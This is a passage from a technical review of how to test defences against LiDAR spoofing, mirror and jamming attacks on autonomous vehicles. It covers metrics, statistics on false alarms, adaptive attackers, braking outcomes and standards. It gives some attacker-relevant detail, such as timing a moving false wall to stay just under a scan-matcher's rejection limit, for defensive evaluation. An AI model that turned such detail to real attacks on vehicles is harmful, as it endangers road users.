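| 3. Add faults | Which faults the detector misses or confuses | The effect of real damage, if the faults are artificial |
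| 4. Replay or simulate attacks | The effect of position, size and timing over many scans | Whether attack equipment could produce the same points |
| 5. Attack a real sensor | Whether the results hold for real false returns | Rare misses, or attacks with better equipment |
| 6. Let an attacker adapt | How far performance falls when the attacker knows the defence | That no stronger attack exists |
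| 7. Drive in closed loop | Collisions and needless stops | The behaviour of other driving software or on other roads |

### Fixing the threat model

A threat model lists what the attacker has, knows and wants. For a LiDAR, it should include the sensor model, the attacker's position and equipment, the widest sector and largest number of points they can control, the length of the attack, and how much they know about the defence. These numbers go out of date. In 2020, CARLO's developers allowed for 200 false points, and in 2023 other researchers injected more than 6,000.

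An evaluation should also list what its tests leave out. Bouferroum and colleagues do this for MirrorGuard, so readers know that its 96% recall does not cover rain.

The designer should also set the pass marks at this stage, and use separate drives for tuning and testing, as Nagata and colleagues did for ISD-SLAM.

### A measure for each task

A single score can't cover detection, identification, isolation and safe driving, because a mechanism can do well at one and badly at another.

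| Task | Measures | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of attacks detected, delay from the first corrupted scan to the alarm, false alarms per hour | Leaving missed attacks out of the average delay without reporting them |
| Identification | Share of each class labelled correctly, and the wrong labels given to the rest | Reporting only overall accuracy |
| Isolation | Share of false returns removed, real returns and real objects lost | Counting losses only over the whole scan |
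| Safe driving | Collisions, needless stops and smallest gap to an obstacle, per drive | Assuming that every missed object leads to a crash |

Suppose a test set contains 95 muddy scans and 5 jammed ones. A classifier that labels every scan "mud" is 95% accurate but never recognises jamming, so the vehicle would wash its sensor during an attack. Reporting results separately for each class makes the missed jamming obvious.

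The error rate for isolation depends on which returns are counted. Over the whole scan, MirrorGuard wrongly removed 0.002% of the returns that were not phantoms. In the region behind the detected boards, where mistakes are most likely, it wrongly removed 48 of 33,906, or 0.14%. Bouferroum and colleagues also counted whole objects. An object detector found 3,296 real objects before the filtering and 3,275 of those afterwards.

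Tests that use an object detector also need a clear definition of success. Guesmi and Shafique describe the usual one, in which a reported box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box and its confidence both exceed set thresholds. Changing either threshold changes the attack's success rate. Success rates for pose attacks also depend on the threshold chosen. Nagata and colleagues required an error of 3 metres in their main tests but 5 metres when comparing wall shapes, so the two sets of success rates aren't comparable.

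### Good scores per point, failures per drive

The nine mirror recordings contain very different numbers of phantom returns, from 191 in one to 7,485 in another. A detector that missed every return in the smallest recording and removed all the others would have a recall of 99.1%, yet it would have failed completely in one drive out of nine. (MirrorGuard in fact removed all 191.)

The timing of the misses matters too. If a phantom has 100 returns in each of 20 scans, a filter has 95% recall whether it misses 5 returns in every scan or all 100 in a single scan. In the first case, the few remaining points may be too sparse to form an object, but in the second, the complete phantom reaches the driving software for a tenth of a second.

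An object detector's scores can also understate the danger. With a confidence limit of 0.35, the object detector CenterPoint labelled the mirror phantom a car in only 13 of 216 scans. But Autoware's planner stops the vehicle for any obstacle in its path, whatever the label. When Bouferroum and colleagues grouped the points without classifying them, a phantom blocked the path in 41 of the 85 scans from the three drives with the largest mirror. With MirrorGuard, a phantom blocked the path in only one of those 85 scans. A test should therefore report results per return, per attack and per drive.

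### Clean drives and the effect of rarity

Clean drives should include the situations most likely to cause false alarms, such as crowds, glass walls, long corridors and people stepping out from behind vans. They also need to be long enough to measure low false-positive rates, because at 10 scans a second even a rate of 0.1% flags 36 scans an hour.

Suppose one two-second attack occurs in 10,000 hours of driving, and the detector flags all 20 attacked scans but also 360,000 clean ones. Only about one flag in 18,000 marks an attacked scan, even though the detector has perfect recall and classifies about 99.9% of clean scans correctly.

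The rarity of attacks limits what the vehicle can reasonably do in response to a single alarm, although it doesn't make the detector worse at catching an attack. Emergency braking 36 times an hour would be far more dangerous than the attack. For even half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise at most one false alarm in 10,000 hours, or one in 360 million scans.

A short test can't demonstrate such a rate. In simulation, MirrorGuard removed nothing from 4,844 clean scans. If p is the chance of a false removal in a scan and the scans are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^4844. The largest p that still gives the result at least a 5% chance comes from

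(1 − p)^4844 = 0.05

which gives p = 0.00062. At 36,000 scans an hour, the perfect result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 22 scans an hour that contain a false removal.

The scans come from only 27 simulated drives of about 18 seconds each. If each drive counts as one sample, the upper limit on the share of drives with a false removal is 10.5%. Even that assumes the drives differ enough to count separately.

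By the same formula, showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in a given number of hours takes about three times that many hours without a false alarm. Showing a rate below one per hour takes about three hours of varied driving, and a rate below one per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours, which a fleet of 100 vehicles driving 10 hours a day would complete in a month.

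The formula works for attacks as well. If a defence succeeds in all 10 attacked drives, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Adding faults

Artificial faults are useful because the designer knows the correct answer for every return. The designer can delete channels, blank out sectors, rotate the scan by a degree or delay it by 100 milliseconds, and vary the severity until the detector fails. The designer should then test the detector on a few recordings with real mud, water or a loosened mounting, since real dirt may scatter light as well as block it. The tests should also include faults that the detector was not designed for, to find out how it labels them.

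### Simulated points and real ones

A laser attack changes when light reaches the receiver, so it can move a false point only along its beam. On most sensors, the false point also replaces the true return from that beam. A simulation that pastes a cluster of points into a scan ignores both limits, so the scan may contain points that no beam could have produced and still include returns from the road behind them. A detector that learns to recognise these errors will do well in the simulator but may fail on a real sensor.

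*Seeing is Deceiving* supplemented its real mirror tests with a simulation that added a random cloud of points where the phantom should appear. Bouferroum and colleagues consider this adequate for testing how driving software reacts to an object, but not for testing a defence that examines individual returns. Their own simulator places a virtual LiDAR at the mirror image of the real one. It keeps only the beams that hit the mirror, deletes the returns that the mirror would hide, and dims the phantom to the brightness measured in real recordings. They checked its geometry against a real mirror indoors, and the median distance from a measured return to the nearest simulated one was 6 centimetres.

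Simulated laser attacks also need realistic timing errors, including the jitter between scans. The object detector can matter just as much. Simulations based on the 2023 measurements of nine LiDARs applied the timing variation of a Robosense Helios to a phantom car. The PointPillars detector reported the car in 2% of cases when trained on KITTI and in every case when trained on nuScenes. A designer who tested only the KITTI version might conclude that the sensor itself protects against the attack, when that protection depends on the software.

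Replaying a recorded attack keeps the sensor's real errors, but the recording may not suit the new scene. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* replayed its laser recordings in Apollo and also tried different patterns of false points, but none of these blind attempts created an obstacle. A defence tested on these attempts would have appeared to stop every attack, so each attack also needs a run without the defence to confirm that it does harm.

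Simulation has the advantage of covering many variations. Nagata and colleagues varied the width of a false wall from 10 to 80 degrees and compared three shapes. Flat and corner-shaped walls were still effective at about half the width a curved wall needed. A designer who tested only the curved wall would overestimate the width an attacker has to control.

### Attacking a real sensor

Physical tests of LiDAR attacks were very limited until recently. Of the eight earlier studies that Sato and colleagues list, five attacked only stationary sensors, and the highest speed in the other three was 5 km/h. No attack came from more than 15 metres away, and none targeted a vehicle controlled by driving software. For attacks on the pose estimate, *SLAMSpoof* describes its test as the first on a real robot during long-distance travel.

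Each physical test needs a baseline without the attack, at the same distances and speeds. For example, jamming the Livox Horizon at 60 km/h succeeded 85% of the time both within 10 metres and at 10 to 20 metres. Without an attack, the object detector missed the pedestrian half the time in the nearer range but never in the farther one, so the farther result is much stronger evidence that jamming caused the misses.

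Sato and colleagues recorded four runs at each speed. Each run contains many scans, but they share the same weather, aim and approach, so four runs give only a rough idea of what would happen in another run. The designer should record the raw data from every run so that later versions of the detector can process the same attack.

These tests also need safety precautions. Sato and colleagues used a private road and an inflatable obstacle, and gave protective goggles to people the laser might reach.

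### Letting the attacker adapt

Next, a separate team should try to defeat the detector:

1. Freeze the detector, including its thresholds.
2. Give the team the code, the thresholds and some clean recordings.
3. Have them search for the attack within the threat model that does the most harm without an alarm.
4. Record the worst result as well as the average.
5. If the designer repairs the weakness, start a new search against the repaired version.

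An attacker can gain a lot from knowing the limit a system uses to reject data. Scan-matching software usually ignores points that seem to have moved too far between scans. In simulations by Nagata and colleagues, a moving false wall caused the largest pose error at 9.8 m/s when this limit was 1 metre, and at 4.9 m/s when it was half a metre. At 10 scans a second, these speeds moved the wall 98 and 49 centimetres per scan, just under the limit in both cases.

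An adaptive test is only as strong as its search for attacks. In their adaptive attacks on MirrorGuard, Bouferroum and colleagues mostly changed one property at a time. A real attacker could combine a brighter phantom with a smaller mirror and a place where cars pass quickly. A failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, so the designer should report how many attempts the testing team made and what it was allowed to change.

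### From false data to braking

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and found that fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle. For example, a stationary phantom car has to be very close to cause hard braking, and placing one within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR is difficult. A moving phantom can be farther away, because the software tracks it and brakes if it predicts that the phantom will cross the vehicle's path, but the attack has to work in scan after scan. This analysis relies on experts' judgement, which they set out in a cause-and-effect graph for each attack. Closed-loop tests are needed to measure how often an attack on the sensor leads to the intended vehicle behaviour.

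*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measured in simulation how two controllers responded to errors added to the list of detected objects. Adaptive cruise control kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Emergency braking began when the time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, fell below 1.2 seconds.

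| Error in the object list | Effect |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 seconds | Collision in 27.3% of highway runs |
| Phantom obstacle | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% | Braking half a second late on average on the highway |
| Distance underestimated | 46.2% more emergency braking |
| Object flickers between scans | Alternate braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

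The collisions happened after the missing vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked too late. In 72.6% of the false braking cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a detector that takes a second to raise an alarm would not have prevented them.

Ganiuly and colleagues also tested simple safeguards in the controllers. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three scans in a row cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. At 10 scans a second, this requirement delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, or 3.3 metres of travel at 60 km/h, and it doesn't prevent braking for a phantom that appears in three or more scans in a row. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced highway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% but lengthened journeys by 6.8%.

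These percentages depend on errors that the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a laser attack would cause a crash. The baseline figures are also inconsistent. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the 720 runs without errors, but the shortest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, which should not have triggered it. The results are more useful for identifying failures to test for than for estimating accident rates.

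### Published evaluations compared

The table covers some of the methods described so far. The last column gives the unit of each rate, because a rate per return cannot be compared with a rate per object.

| Method | Data | Attack | Adaptive attacker | Driving outcome with the defence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, three sensors | 20 runs of a small robot | Real interference and altered data | Calculated only | Not measured | 0.86% false positives, 0.97% false negatives, per time step |
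| Zhang and colleagues (2022), sector search | Simulated drone | Simulated | No | One simulated flight per scenario | No detection rate |
| CARLO | KITTI | Simulated | Yes, but could only shift and rotate the phantom | Not measured | Attack success below 9.5% |
| Shadow-Catcher | KITTI | Simulated | Calculated only | Not measured | 94% of phantoms found, 6.9% of real objects flagged |
| PULSAR-Net | KITTI, nuScenes and a prototype sensor | Simulated and physical | Discussed only | Not measured | 73% of erased vehicles restored while moving |
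| ISD-SLAM, Nagata and colleagues | Public recordings | Simulated | No | Pose error only | Precision 0.96, recall 0.97 |
| MirrorGuard, Bouferroum and colleagues | Nine real drives and simulation | Physical and simulated | Yes, simulated | Simulated stops and crashes | Recall 96.3%, precision 98.3%, per return |

MirrorGuard has the most complete of the seven evaluations, but its physical recordings come from a single site. Nagata and colleagues tested their attack, but not their defence, on a real sensor. None of the seven evaluations measured collisions or needless stops on a real vehicle, though Sato and colleagues observed one of each on a vehicle without a defence. The obvious next experiment is to repeat those drives with a detector running.

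### Data for repeating the tests

Clean data are easy to find. KITTI and nuScenes provide labelled road scenes, and *Semantic2D* provides labelled indoor scans from a 2D sensor. The public MCD recordings, which Nagata and colleagues used, are suitable for testing the pose. The sensor maker Ouster offers sample recordings of city drives, two of which served as clean data for MirrorGuard.

Recordings of real attacks are much scarcer. *Ghost-FWL* contains labelled but accidental reflections from glass. Bouferroum and colleagues obtained the nine mirror drives from the researchers who recorded them and do not release them publicly. Most designers will have to simulate attacks on clean data and record a small physical set with their own sensor. Publishing that set, with the sensor model and firmware version, would let others test their detectors on the same attacks.

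### What the standards require

Vehicle regulations require security tests but leave most of the details to the manufacturer and the approval authority. UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to assess the cybersecurity risks to a vehicle type and to test their protective measures before approval. ISO/SAE 21434, published the same year, covers the engineering process from threat analysis to validation and does not prescribe particular technologies. Neither document sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of false alarms for spoofed LiDAR data.

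Two safety standards cover causes other than attacks. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance because a sensor can't cope with a situation, and it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO 21448 therefore applies to a phantom object caused by a reflection in a shop window, but cybersecurity rules apply if someone deliberately placed a mirror to cause it. The same recordings can be used as evidence under ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity rules.

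IEC 61496-3 is the product standard for 2D safety scanners. Its 2018 edition includes tests with dirt on the window and with interfering light, including light from a second scanner of the same design. These tests cover accidental interference, so passing them is not evidence that a scanner can withstand an attacker who times the pulses. A fourth edition was published in 2025, and designers should use it to plan their tests.
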